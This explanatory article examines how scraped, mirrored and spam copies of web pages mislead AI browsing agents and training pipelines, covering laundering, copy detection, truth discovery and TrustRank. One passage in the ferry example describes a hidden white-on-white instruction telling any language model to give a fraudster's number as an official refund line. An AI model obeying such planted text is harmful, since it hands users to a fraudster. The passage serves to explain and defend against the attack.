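# Scraper, mirror and spam sites as a risk to AI browsing agents and training data

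## How copied pages lose their source, and how AI systems come to read them

Much of the text on the web appears at more than one address. Newspapers print agency stories under licence, universities keep copies of software archives, and the owners of advertising sites copy whatever draws visitors. Browsing agents are language models that search the web, open pages, and answer or act on what they read. They find these copies in search results, and developers also collect the copies as training data for language models. A copy often lacks its provenance, the record of who produced the content, when, and what has happened to it since. A model may then mistake five copies of one article for five separate reports, credit the wrong publisher, or repeat a sentence that someone inserted into the text.

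Content laundering is republishing content so that readers, human or machine, can no longer see where it came from. Bellingcat's *The Information Laundromat*, a guide to a search tool of the same name, uses the term for reprinting that masks the original publisher, often a state-sponsored one. Laundering can also be an unintended result of copying for profit.

### The kinds of site

| Kind | What it is | Everyday example | Legitimate? |
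|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper site | A site filled with text copied automatically from other sites, usually to earn advertising money | A recipe site whose software copies food blogs overnight and puts advertisements around them | No |
| Mirror site | A full or near-full copy of another site at a different address | A university server that carries the download pages of Debian, a free operating system | Yes, if the owner agrees; a cloned bank site is a fraud |
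| Search spam, or SEO spam | Pages made to rank in search results rather than to inform | Casino pages at the old web address of a primary school | No |
| Aggregator | A site that gathers other outlets' articles in one place | A news portal listing the day's headlines from fifty papers | Usually, if it links to the originals or pays for them |
| Syndication | Licensed republication | A local newspaper printing an Associated Press story | Yes |

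Google's spam policies are the nearest thing the web has to a common rulebook on copying. They define scraping to include republishing other sites' content without adding value "or even citing the original source", as well as publishing copies that differ from the original by a few swapped synonyms. A separate rule covers mass production of unoriginal pages by any method, including generative AI. Google's current definition of spam also includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in Google Search. Google accepts wire services and syndicated news under its rules on third-party content. These policies govern only Google's rankings and do not determine whether a copy is lawful or accurate.

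*Yesterday's News* (2024), a paper on misinformation detectors, leaves aggregators out of its catalogue of publishers because they either produce nothing of their own or mix their own articles with ones from other, usually more reputable, outlets. A reliability score for the whole site is then a poor guide to any single article on it, which is a problem for an agent that judges pages by their domain name.

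An unfamiliar address is also weak grounds for suspicion. In *Are Imposter Domains Re-Publishing Your Website?*, Harker lists translation services, web archives and university library proxies among the systems that serve full copies of other people's pages. Harker works for Akamai, which delivers web pages for their owners, and reports that these harmless services account for most views of republished pages in Akamai's data. However, the data include only copies that still contain the original site's tracking script, which a careful scraper deletes.

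### One article, three copyings

Suppose a reporter at the *Harbour Post*, an invented local newspaper, writes on a Monday that a ferry company may have overcharged as many as 4,000 passengers by £12 each. The article includes the reporter's name, the date and a link to a statement by the local consumer office. In the last paragraph, the reporter warns that the figure is a first estimate. On Wednesday the office recounts and finds 1,400, and the *Harbour Post* corrects its page.

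By then a sister paper has already printed the story, with permission and a credit to the *Harbour Post*. An editor there cut the end, including the warning, to make the story fit. The new headline is "Ferry firm overcharged 4,000". On Wednesday nobody at the sister paper thinks of the correction.

Client newspapers routinely trim agency copy. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) imitated this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* by removing the dateline and the agency's credit, dropping the first line and cutting the last 30% of the text. Headlines vary more than the text. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) describes articles with almost the same wording but very different titles. Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, found that alternative outlets often change the emotional tone and bias of the titles they copy.

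On Thursday a scraper site copies the sister paper's page. Its software keeps the article's body but drops the byline, the credit and the link to the consumer office. It stamps the page with Thursday's date, so the wrong figure now looks newer than the correction. A rewriting program swaps some words to disguise the copy and in the process changes "£12" to "12%". The site puts new advertisements around the text, which its owner has probably never read.

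A week later, a fraudster builds a page for people searching for a ferry refund phone number. The page reuses the scraper's paragraphs, falsely adds that passengers must apply by telephone within seven days, and gives the fraudster's number. White text on a white background at the bottom instructs any language model that processes the page to give this number as the company's official refund line. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection. Hiding text is an old trick for manipulating search engines, and Google's policies list white-on-white text, zero-size fonts and text positioned off the screen as examples.

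Only the fraudster meant any harm, but the earlier copying helps the fraud page a good deal, because a professional reporter originally wrote most of its paragraphs and they still read that way.

### Where the phrase "information laundering" comes from

Writers compared the spread of ideas to money laundering many years before AI search. In 2003, the journalist Nicholas Confessore used the phrase "idea laundering" for corporate arguments that reached the public through apparently independent outlets. Adam Klein of Pace University developed a related theory in a 2012 article, "Slipping Racism into the Mainstream: A Theory of Information Laundering". In *Hate Speech in the Information Age* (2017), Klein compares hate speech to dirty money. In his account, it passes through blogs, social networks and search engines, whose owners need not intend any harm, and comes out looking like ordinary knowledge.

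*Information Laundering and Globalized Media* objects that Klein ties the idea too closely to the internet. Arjomand's counterexample is from 1972, when three leading Indian newspapers reproduced a story about CIA plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi. Arjomand's source attributes the story to Soviet intelligence. It had first appeared in a Kuwaiti daily known for moderation, and communist members of parliament used it to demand an official inquiry. The objection is a good one, because the scheme relied on the newspapers' reputations and needed no search engine. Arjomand allows that the internet may have made laundering possible for fringe groups with little money. The mild end of the same spectrum includes "churnalism", the practice of passing off lightly revised press releases and agency copy as a newspaper's own reporting.

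The most developed account of information laundering comes from research on state propaganda. *Information Laundering in Germany* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describes three phases borrowed from money laundering. In placement, an actor distorts a piece of information, on purpose or by accident. In layering, a network of intermediaries distorts it further and spreads it. In integration, legitimate media or social media users accept the result. Harrell, Master and colleagues (2025) have since developed a taxonomy of the actors and techniques involved.

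By this definition, information laundering always involves distortion. Carrasco Rodríguez uses a separate term, "source magnification", for sharing that only increases the number of apparent sources. Content laundering is broader and includes copying without distortion, as when a scraper reproduces an article exactly but deletes the byline.

### How a page reaches a browsing agent

A passenger who wants the £12 back asks an AI assistant how to get it. The assistant works in a loop:

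1. The model turns the question into a search query, perhaps "ferry overcharge refund phone".
2. A search engine returns a ranked list. For each result the model receives a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two from the page, sometimes with a date.
3. The model chooses which results to open. It has little to go on beyond the title and the snippet, and the title is a part of the article that copiers often rewrite, so one story can look like several.
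4. A program downloads the chosen pages and reduces them to plain text. Colours and font sizes usually disappear in the process, and white letters on a white background can reach the model looking like any other sentence.
5. The model either searches again or writes an answer with links to pages it has used. An agent with further tools may also act, for instance by filling in a form or making a payment.

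Deployed AI search tools, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, run some version of this loop, often a shorter one. They base some answers only on snippets or stored extracts.

No step in the loop requires anyone to establish where a page's text came from. The search engine may have grouped some duplicates before the list reached the model, and the model may detect that two pages share a paragraph. But when the scraper copied the page, it dropped the *Harbour Post*'s credit line, which would have identified the source.

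### How a page reaches a training set

Collecting training data starts with a crawl, not a user's question. In a crawl, a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers start from the public archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit. Software then extracts the main text of each page and filters out text that looks like gibberish, is in the wrong language or seems low quality. A filter based on writing quality will tend to keep a scraper's copy of a news article, because a journalist wrote most of the text.

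The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. A program looks for near-duplicates, pages whose text is almost the same, and keeps one from each group, which may not be the original. If the *Harbour Post* blocks crawlers and the scraper does not, the original was never in the collection. A thoroughly reworded copy may go undetected and remain alongside the page that was kept. Developers deduplicate mainly to save computing and, as Metales and colleagues note, to reduce memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce training text word for word. Deduplication does not show how many sources support a claim.

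In the last step, the model learns to predict the remaining text piece by piece. Most pipelines leave the page's address out of that text, so whatever the model retains about the ferry company isn't linked to a publisher.

A bad page in an agent's search results spoils particular answers, but those answers usually include a link that the user can check, and the problem ends when the search engine drops the page. Whatever a model absorbs in training stays until someone retrains or corrects the model, and it can appear in answers that cite no source. A continual learner, a model that keeps updating itself from incoming text such as news, falls between these two cases.

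### Three errors

An agent that opens all four versions of the ferry story finds the figure of 4,000 on three pages and 1,400 on one. If it goes by the number of pages, it picks the outdated 4,000, because it has counted copies as separate sources. Propagandists exploit the same habit in people. According to *How the Kremlin launders disinformation around the globe*, an article by the Centre for Information Resilience, the spreading of laundered stories relies on the premise that audiences trust information more when different organisations report it. In training, a model processes a claim that appears on fifty pages fifty times, unless deduplication removes the copies.

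An agent can credit the wrong publisher in two ways. It may link to the scraper as the source of the reporter's work, which deprives the *Harbour Post* of a reader and sends the user to a worse page. Or it may name the *Harbour Post* as the source of the seven-day deadline, which the paper never printed. The second error is worse for the passenger, who now has good reason to believe the false deadline. Some site owners deliberately encourage this confusion. *Disinformation optimised*, an article on search engines and "junk news", describes sites that counterfeit professional news brands.

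The remaining error is to treat material inserted into a copy as part of the original page. This material could be the phone number, the deadline, the accidental "12%" or the hidden instruction, and an agent may even obey the instruction.

These errors often occur together, but each can occur alone. A faithful mirror can inflate the count of sources or be credited in place of the original, even though it adds nothing to the text. If only one page covers a subject, altering that page can introduce a false phone number without any copies to support it. The errors therefore need different remedies. Removing duplicates corrects the count, but it doesn't remove a fraudulent phone number from the remaining page.

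### Similar text, dependence, independence and truth

Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties that are easily confused in discussions of copied pages. Textual similarity is the amount of wording that two pages share. Information dependence means that one report derives from another. Source independence means that two reports' writers gathered their information separately. Corroboration is their term for whether the claim is true. Software can measure similarity and use it to estimate dependence. Judging independence or truth usually requires some knowledge from outside the text.

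Each of the four can be present without the next. Two unrelated articles may look alike because they share a long cookie notice or paywall message. A language model can reword the *Harbour Post* article so thoroughly that almost none of its phrasing remains, but the result still depends entirely on that article. Two reporters who each summarise the same press release share a source even though neither copied the other. So do outlets that agree in advance to publish the same falsehood, which Metales and colleagues call collusion. Even independent reports can be wrong, since two reporters can interview different passengers and both be misled.

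Copying a claim does not make it false. If the consumer office's recount is right, the figure of 1,400 is still right on a scraper site. But the copy gives readers no further reason to believe the figure, and neither would a licensed reprint in a respected newspaper, because both repeat the same source.

### Trust calibration and data voids

An agent should trust a copied page in proportion to the page's reliability, a match called trust calibration. If the agent believes the fraud page, a passenger loses money. If it rejects every site it does not recognise, it also rejects the library proxy, the authorised mirror and the small-town paper that broke the story. A single score per website is not enough, because a page can be more reliable on some facts than on others. The scraper's page may deserve some trust on the name of the ferry company, less on the number of passengers, and none on the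 size of the overcharge.

Calibration is hardest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. The *Harbour Post* and the consumer office have both published on the overcharging, so that topic is not a data void, but the refund phone number may well be one. If the ferry company handles claims only through a web form and never says that it has no phone line, no honest page contains the number the passenger asked for, and the search engine can match the query only to pages whose authors made one up.

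## What a copy is worth as evidence, and how copying can be inferred

How much a repeated report should raise an agent's confidence depends on how the report came about. Suppose a passenger hears a rumour that the ferry company also overcharged for bicycles, and puts its probability at 0.10. A local newspaper would print the story with probability 0.6 if the rumour were true and 0.2 if it were false. A printed report is therefore three times as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this number, 0.6 divided by 0.2, the likelihood ratio.

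Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.10 equals odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 3.

| What the passenger has found | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rumour | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One report | 3 to 9 | 0.25 |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 9 | 0.50 |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 9 | 0.75 |
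| One report and two copies of it | 3 to 9 | 0.25 |
| Ten copies, wrongly counted as ten independent reports | 59,049 to 9 | over 0.999 |

The two copies add no evidence because a scraper that copies everything the *Harbour Post* prints will carry the bicycle story whether or not it is true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. An agent that mistakes ten such pages for ten newspapers becomes almost certain of a claim that still has a 75% chance of being false. Experiments are needed to measure how often language models make this mistake.

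### A second report that may be a copy

Usually the agent can't be sure that a page is a copy. Let c be the probability that the second page copied the first. If it did, it was bound to agree. If it didn't, its author reported the story with probability 0.6 or 0.2, as before. The likelihood ratio of the second report is therefore

(c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

The ratio falls from 3 when c is 0 to 1 when c is 1, and most of the drop comes early. At c = 0.5, an even chance of copying, it is already down to 1.33. At c = 0.8 it is about 1.10, which moves the passenger only from 0.25 to 0.27.

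If ten more pages repeat a claim and each independently has an 80% chance of being a copy, together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 2.5, less than a single independent report would. If one owner runs all ten and copied either all of them or none, they multiply the odds by only 1.002. The factor is this small because unanimity is itself evidence of copying. Ten independent newspapers that each print a true story 60% of the time would all print it less than 1% of the time.

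A copy carries evidence if the copier would have behaved differently had the claim been false. Suppose the sister paper's editor telephones the consumer office before reprinting anything, and so runs 90% of the true stories and 30% of the false ones. The reprint then has a likelihood ratio of 3, as good as an independent report, even if every word comes from the *Harbour Post*. If the editor only glances at each story and runs 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, the ratio is only about 1.1. Calling the office also can't catch the office's own errors. If the editor had called on the Monday about the first ferry story, the office would have confirmed its mistaken estimate of 4,000.

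In statistical research on pooling experts' opinions, Clemen and Winkler showed in 1985 that a group of experts who share information can be worth less than a group who do not, as recounted in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009). That research assumed the dependence between experts was known, but on the web somebody has to work out c from the pages themselves.

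### Shared mistakes

In the ferry story, the scraper's software turned "£12" into "12%". Many sites could have reported £12 independently, but a page with 12% almost certainly copied it from the scraper, directly or through another copy. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to a teacher marking a multiple-choice quiz. Shared wrong answers suggest that one pupil copied from another more strongly than shared right answers, which both pupils may have learned by studying.

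*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a formula for sites that fill in the same table of facts, such as who wrote each book. Each entry has one true value and a number of possible false ones. The figures below follow from the formula if sites err independently on 20% of entries, each entry has 100 equally likely false values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries.

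| What two sites do on one entry | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| Give the same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Give different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | ÷ 5 |

One shared mistake is about as strong evidence of copying as 33 shared truths. The factor of 400 depends heavily on how many wrong answers are possible, and with five possible false values it falls to about 20. It also assumes that the wrong answers are equally likely, but Dong and colleagues note that an out-of-date value can turn up more often than others. The ferry figure of 4,000 is out of date, and two reporters could each have taken it from the consumer office on Monday, so sharing it is much weaker evidence of copying than sharing "12%".

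*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) reuses the standard illustration, in which five sites list where five computer scientists work. Only site 1 is right about all five. Sites 4 and 5 copy site 3, and site 5 makes an error while copying.

| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | MIT | Microsoft | Microsoft | UC Irvine | Google |
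| Site 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft | Microsoft | AT&T | Google |
| Site 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |
| Site 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |
| Site 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |
| Majority of sites 1 to 3 | MIT | Microsoft | Microsoft | tie | Google |
| Majority of all five | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |

A vote among the three original sites gets four people right and ties on Carey. Adding the two copiers makes the vote wrong on three of the five people. Counting agreements doesn't expose the copiers, because sites 1 and 2 also agree on three of the five entries. But sites 3, 4 and 5 share three false values, while everything sites 1 and 2 share is true.

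### Estimating copying and truth together

There is a circle here. To spot shared mistakes one must know which values are false, and to find out which are false one must know whose votes to discount. Dong and colleagues go round the circle repeatedly:

1. For every pair of sites, estimate the probability of copying. In the first round, allow for each shared value being either true or false.
2. Add up the votes for each value, discounting a site by the chance that it copied its value from a site already counted.
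3. Treat the winning values as true and return to step 1, until the winners stop changing.

In the first round on the five sites, the method estimates the probability of copying at 0.87 between sites 1 and 2 and 0.99 among sites 3, 4 and 5. After discounting for copying, the three votes that put Halevy at Washington total 1.24 and the two for Google total 1.3, so Google narrowly wins. In the second round, the values shared by sites 1 and 2 count as true, so the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18 and Google's total rises to 1.85. The method ends with the correct affiliations for four people but still wrongly places Carey at BEA.

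To get the right answer for Carey, the method also has to weight sites by accuracy. If a site is right with probability A and a question has n possible false answers, the site multiplies the odds of the value it gives by nA/(1 − A). With five false answers, that factor is about 162 for a site that is right 97% of the time, 7.5 for one that is right 60% of the time, and 3.3 for one that is right 40% of the time. Sites 1, 2 and 3 have roughly these accuracies, which gives UC Irvine a probability of about 0.9. The program also has to estimate the accuracies. It starts every site at 0.8, and after eleven rounds its estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, while the true fractions are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

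The estimate must account for copying from the first round. If that round were a simple vote, site 3 would win because so many sites copy it. Its errors would then be counted as true, and its copiers would appear to share only true values.

The discount in step 2 is a shortcut: if there is an 80% chance that a site copied, the site counts as a fifth of a vote. In the bicycle example, a fifth of a vote would multiply the odds by 1.25, but the exact ratio is 1.10, so the method gives probable copies somewhat too much weight.

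Computer scientists call this sort of joint estimation truth discovery. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain that these methods share the principle of giving more weight to sources that are often right and accepting the values that high-weight sources support. In the survey's example, two of three sources give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, but the method still returns Hawaii because the third source has been more accurate about other politicians. Not all truth discovery methods look for copying.

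### Who copied whom

An agent can discount a copy without knowing which page came first, but it needs to know which site copied the other to credit the right publisher. Dong and colleagues infer this from accuracy, because copied values should be about as accurate as the site they came from. Suppose site A is right 90% of the time and site B 50%, and they share ten values, nine of them true. If a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other site, each shared true value multiplies the odds that B copied A, rather than the reverse, by 1.65, and the shared false value divides them by 5. Together, the ten values multiply those odds by about 18.

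This test fails when the sites are equally accurate. Sites 3 and 4 in the example are identical, and after eleven rounds the program still gives each direction a probability of 0.49. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) adds other clues, including formatting. A bookshop that lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and the next as "Jonathan Lazar" has probably taken the two records from shops that write names differently. Another clue is whether the agreements come in blocks. In one of the paper's examples, two sites agree on 17 entries out of 25. If the agreements are scattered, they barely count as evidence of copying (1.37 to 1), but if they fill three complete records the figure is 188 to 1.

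Dates are a poor substitute for these clues. A scraper can put any date on a page, and Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that an independent source looks like a copier if it is slow to update.

### How well the models work

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops with a total of 24,364 listings for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the resulting author lists against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting got 71% right, weighting shops by accuracy got 79%, discounting copies got 83%, and doing both got 87%. Allowing for similar spellings brought the full method to 89%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops got 58% right, worse than a vote among all of them, which suggests that sites don't simply copy whoever is most reliable.

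Other datasets give more mixed results. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, reimplemented twelve methods and found that none was always best. On flight times and gates, adding copy detection to an accuracy-weighted method raised its precision (the share of accepted values that were correct) from 0.79 to 0.91. On weather data, the same addition lowered precision from 0.64 to 0.52. On the bookshop listings, plain voting already reached 0.98 under a different scoring rule, leaving little room for improvement. These results suggest that inferring copying is useful but not safe to apply blindly, since a wrong inference discards valid votes.

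Detecting copying is also slow. For the 877 bookshops, voting took 0.2 seconds and the full method took about three minutes, and the web has far more sites than that. Li, Dong and colleagues say in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that looking for copies can make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower.

### Comparing the wording

These models need many entries that line up across sites. News articles and forum posts rarely provide that, so for ordinary pages the usual approach is to compare the text. Take a sentence from the ferry story:

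"The ferry company overcharged as many as 4,000 passengers by £12 each."

A program records every run of three consecutive words in the sentence, such as "the ferry company" and "ferry company overcharged". These overlapping runs are called shingles, and the sentence has ten. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. It is 1 when the two sets of shingles are identical and 0 when they have none in common.

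| Version | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint that stops after "passengers" | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Scraper's version, with "12%" for "£12" | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| "Up to 4,000 ferry passengers each paid £12 too much." | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The trimmed reprint scores high because cutting the end of a text leaves the other shingles unchanged. The reworded sentence scores zero even though it keeps every fact. The scraper's sentence contains a wrong fact and still counts as a near-duplicate, so an agent should never take a high score as assurance that the text is unaltered.

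Longer shingles produce fewer chance matches, but edits break them more easily. Replacing every fifth word breaks every five-word shingle, and a program that swaps in synonyms can do that without changing the structure of any sentence.

Comparing full sets of shingles is impractical for a large collection, since 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. MinHash, which Metales and colleagues credit to Broder (1997), replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number on each page. Each distinct shingle across two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages' smallest numbers match if, and only if, both pages contain that shingle, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with,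 for example, 64 hash functions, and the share that match estimates the similarity. For the trimmed reprint, about 45 would match on average. At a similarity of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups pages so that only those with some matching numbers are compared.

Metales and colleagues' detector, which used five-word shingles, 64 hash functions and a threshold of 0.6, linked 92% of 200 trimmed news reprints to the originals. When they had the language model phi4 retell the same 200 articles in its own words, the detector linked none of them. The median similarity of the phi4 versions to the originals was 0.04. The detector also missed all 200 retellings by each of two other models.

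A detector that catches 92% of copies has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, if it misses each one independently. For the passenger with the bicycle rumour, one copy mistaken for a new source is enough to raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.50.

The detector also produces false matches. In a sample of 150 pairs it had linked, 27 shared only standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated nearly all of these errors but also removed seven real links.

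### Copying that leaves little trace

A site that copies an accurate source shares almost nothing but true values with it, so evidence of copying builds up slowly, at a factor of 1.2 per value. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) criticises the earlier models on this point, because they work well on shared errors but poorly on shared truths. While the source stays accurate, undetected copying does little harm, because the extra votes mostly go to true claims. But when a reliable source makes a rare mistake, its copiers have no history of shared errors, so the mistake appears to have independent support. Lowering the threshold for suspecting copying would wrongly flag independent sites, since two careful bookshops will have nearly identical catalogues without any copying.

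Shared mistakes can also make independent sources look like copies. Pochampally and colleagues describe five programs that extracted facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Two of them recorded that Obama had died in 1982 because both misread the same sentence about his father. Neither had copied the other, but a detector that treats shared errors as a sign of copying would flag them as possible copies.

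When several sites copy one origin, the models tend to report that the copiers also copied each other. This matters little for counting, because the whole group should count roughly once anyway, but it makes tracing the story to its origin unreliable. Dong and colleagues examined 18 weather sites, using a partial answer key of 14 copying links drawn from the sites' own statements and from manual comparison. Half of the links that the 2009 model reported were correct, and it found 43% of those in the key. Their improved method considers all the sites together and checks whether each link is still needed once the others are included. Copying from a third site may explain the values two sites share if the third has all of them, but it can't explain 30 shared values that the third lacks. The improved method raised both figures to 79%. However, two of the actual origins were outside the collection,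 and when an origin is missing, the method can wrongly infer that its copiers copied each other.

Chains of copying cause similar confusion. The 2010 method traced copying among the bookshops through as many as nine steps. Text detectors have a simpler problem. Metales and colleagues put pages into a copy chain whenever a series of near-duplicates connects them, so a chain can include two articles that each summarise a press release and a third that copies one of them. A copy chain is therefore a cluster of similar pages and doesn't show who copied whom.

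All the source-dependence models assume that an independent site is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. That assumption may not hold in a data void. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated a collection in which 80% of sites always gave false values and 20% always gave true ones. Even without deliberate copying, most methods did worse than random guessing when each question had only a few competing answers.

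Collusion is even harder to detect, because site owners who agree on a falsehood can write it up separately, and comparing the wording will not connect their pages. Metales and colleagues leave this problem open. If the owners collude often enough on questions with many possible wrong answers, their shared errors accumulate and a model like Dong's will start to treat their sites as dependent. But that requires a long record of claims that someone has already checked, and a passenger's assistant looking for a refund number has only one claim.

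## How much of the web is copied or spam, and what search engines do about it

Metales and colleagues ran a text detector on 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets. They drew the articles at random from the 2017–2019 part of CC-News, Common Crawl's archive of news sites. The detector linked 37,705 of the articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. It works well enough to count plain reprints, although it missed every article reworded by a language model.

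### Copying among news sites

The detector compared the first 2,000 characters of each article and ignored matches within a single outlet. Other settings change the result little. Comparing whole articles raises the share to 19.4%, and with looser or stricter similarity thresholds it stays between 17.4% and 19.9%. The share is 18.9% after removing the login pages and paywall notices that caused the false matches.

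The size of the sample matters more, because it holds only about 28% of the archive and the detector can link an article to its copy only if both are in the sample. If a story has one copy in the archive, the chance that the sample includes that copy is 28%, while for a story with ten copies, the chance that it includes at least one is about 96%. The true share of copied articles is therefore higher than 18.9%, and the copied articles that the detector misses are probably stories that only one or two other outlets ran.

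The linked articles formed 12,243 copy chains. Most of them (7,550) involved two outlets, and only 165 involved more than ten. The earliest article in a chain was most often on the site of a news agency such as Reuters, or of a client that carried agency material.

Metales and colleagues then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match.

| Reason the two articles matched | Pairs |
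|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belong to one media group | 40 |
| One licensed other material, such as a column, or both did | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| An aggregator republished the other outlet's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, including 30 that the detector had not linked, without seeing the drafts. They agreed every time on whether the articles depended on each other or on a shared source, and 84 times on the exact label. Several of their disagreements involved newspapers in one group that had all printed the same agency story, a case that fits two rows of the table.

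Agencies, shared ownership and licensing account for 114 of the 123 genuine matches, so the count mostly measures ordinary republishing by newspapers and is weak evidence about scraper sites. CC-News collects from news outlets, so it would not include a site that steals recipes or software manuals. The articles also predate the cheap language models that can now reword a page for a scraper. The count is still a useful warning for an agent that reads the news, because a reprint adds no new evidence for a claim, even when it is licensed.

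*Google Uses ~40 Canonicalization Signals*, by Stox, reports a much larger figure from the Google analyst Gary Illyes, who has said that about 60% of the internet is duplicate. Stox works for Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings. The 60% probably includes a lot of repetition within single sites, since one shop can have separate addresses for the mobile and desktop versions of a page and for the same product list sorted by price or by name. It is therefore not an estimate of how much text people have taken from each other.

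### How spammers raise a page's rank

Published counts of search spam are mostly old. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, lists three from the early 2000s. Inspectors found spam on 6.9% of 535 pages from a 2002 crawl, on 8.1% of 751 pages from a crawl that ended in early 2003, and on 18% of 748 sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina concluded that 10–15% of web content was probably spam. The evidence for that range is thin, because the rates in both page samples fall below it and the AltaVista sample deliberately favoured prominent sites.

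Their classification of techniques is less dated than the numbers. It divides spamming into boosting, which raises a page's rank, and hiding, which conceals the boosting from human readers.

Some spammers boost a page's ranking by changing its words. Search engines of the time scored a page partly by how often it used the searcher's words, giving rare words more weight. If "refund" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of the 40 pages in a collection, it adds 6/30 × 40/4, or 2 points, to the page's score. A spammer can raise this score by repeating the word, or paste in a whole dictionary to match as many queries as possible.

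Several boosting techniques depend on copying:

- **Weaving** inserts advertising terms at random points in a copied text, such as a news article.
- **Stitching** glues together sentences from different sources so that the page matches searches on all their subjects.
- **Directory cloning** copies a large list of links, because some ranking methods reward pages that link to many respected sites.
- **A honey pot** is a useful resource, such as a copy of a software manual, with hidden links to the spammer's other pages. People link to the manual and unknowingly raise the rank of the spam.

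Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say weaving works best when the original text is on a subject so rare that few relevant pages exist. In such a data void, even a badly ranked page can reach the top of the results.

Spammers also buy lapsed web addresses to benefit from links that other sites made to the previous owner. They hide what they are doing by using invisible text, redirecting visitors as soon as a page loads, or cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to a search engine's crawler and another to people. The server can recognise the crawler by its network address or by the name sent with its requests.

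### TrustRank

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a defence based on the observation that people who run good sites seldom link to spam. An expert checks a small set of pages by hand, and a program then passes trust from the good ones along their links. This method does not require a separate detector for each spam trick.

TrustRank is a variant of PageRank, the best-known method of scoring pages by their links. In both, each page's score is

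score(p) = α × (the sum, over all pages q that link to p, of score(q) ÷ number of links on q) + (1 − α) × d(p).

α is usually 0.85, so a page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. The term d(p) is a fixed allowance. PageRank gives every page the same allowance, 1 divided by the number of pages, while TrustRank divides the whole allowance among the hand-checked seed pages and gives the others nothing.

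The paper's first example is a web of four pages, which can stand for four pages in the ferry story. The consumer office's page links to the *Harbour Post*, which links to a passengers' forum. The forum links back to the *Post* and also to the fraud page, through a link the fraudster posted. The only seed is the consumer office's page, which an expert has checked.

TrustRank starts with a score of 1 for the office and 0 for the rest. In the first round, the *Post* receives 0.85 and the office receives its allowance of 0.15. In the second round, the *Post* passes 85% of its score to the forum. The scores have settled by round 20. The table compares them with PageRank scores, before and after the fraudster creates 100 extra pages that all link to the fraud page.

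| Page | PageRank | PageRank with 100 extra pages | TrustRank, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer office (seed) | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| *Harbour Post* | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Passengers' forum | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| Fraud page | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.07 |

Under PageRank, the extra pages raise the fraud page's score to about 25 times the *Post*'s, because each has its own baseline score to pass on. Under TrustRank, they have no effect, since no trusted page links to them. But the single forum link still gives the fraud page a TrustRank score of 0.07, while an honest page with no incoming links would get zero.

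Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on AltaVista's index of 31 million sites. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how many others a program could reach from them by following links. Many of the top-ranked sites were spammers' copies of a well-known web directory. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, they examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178, choosing only sites with an identifiable organisation behind them, such as a university, a company or a government body.

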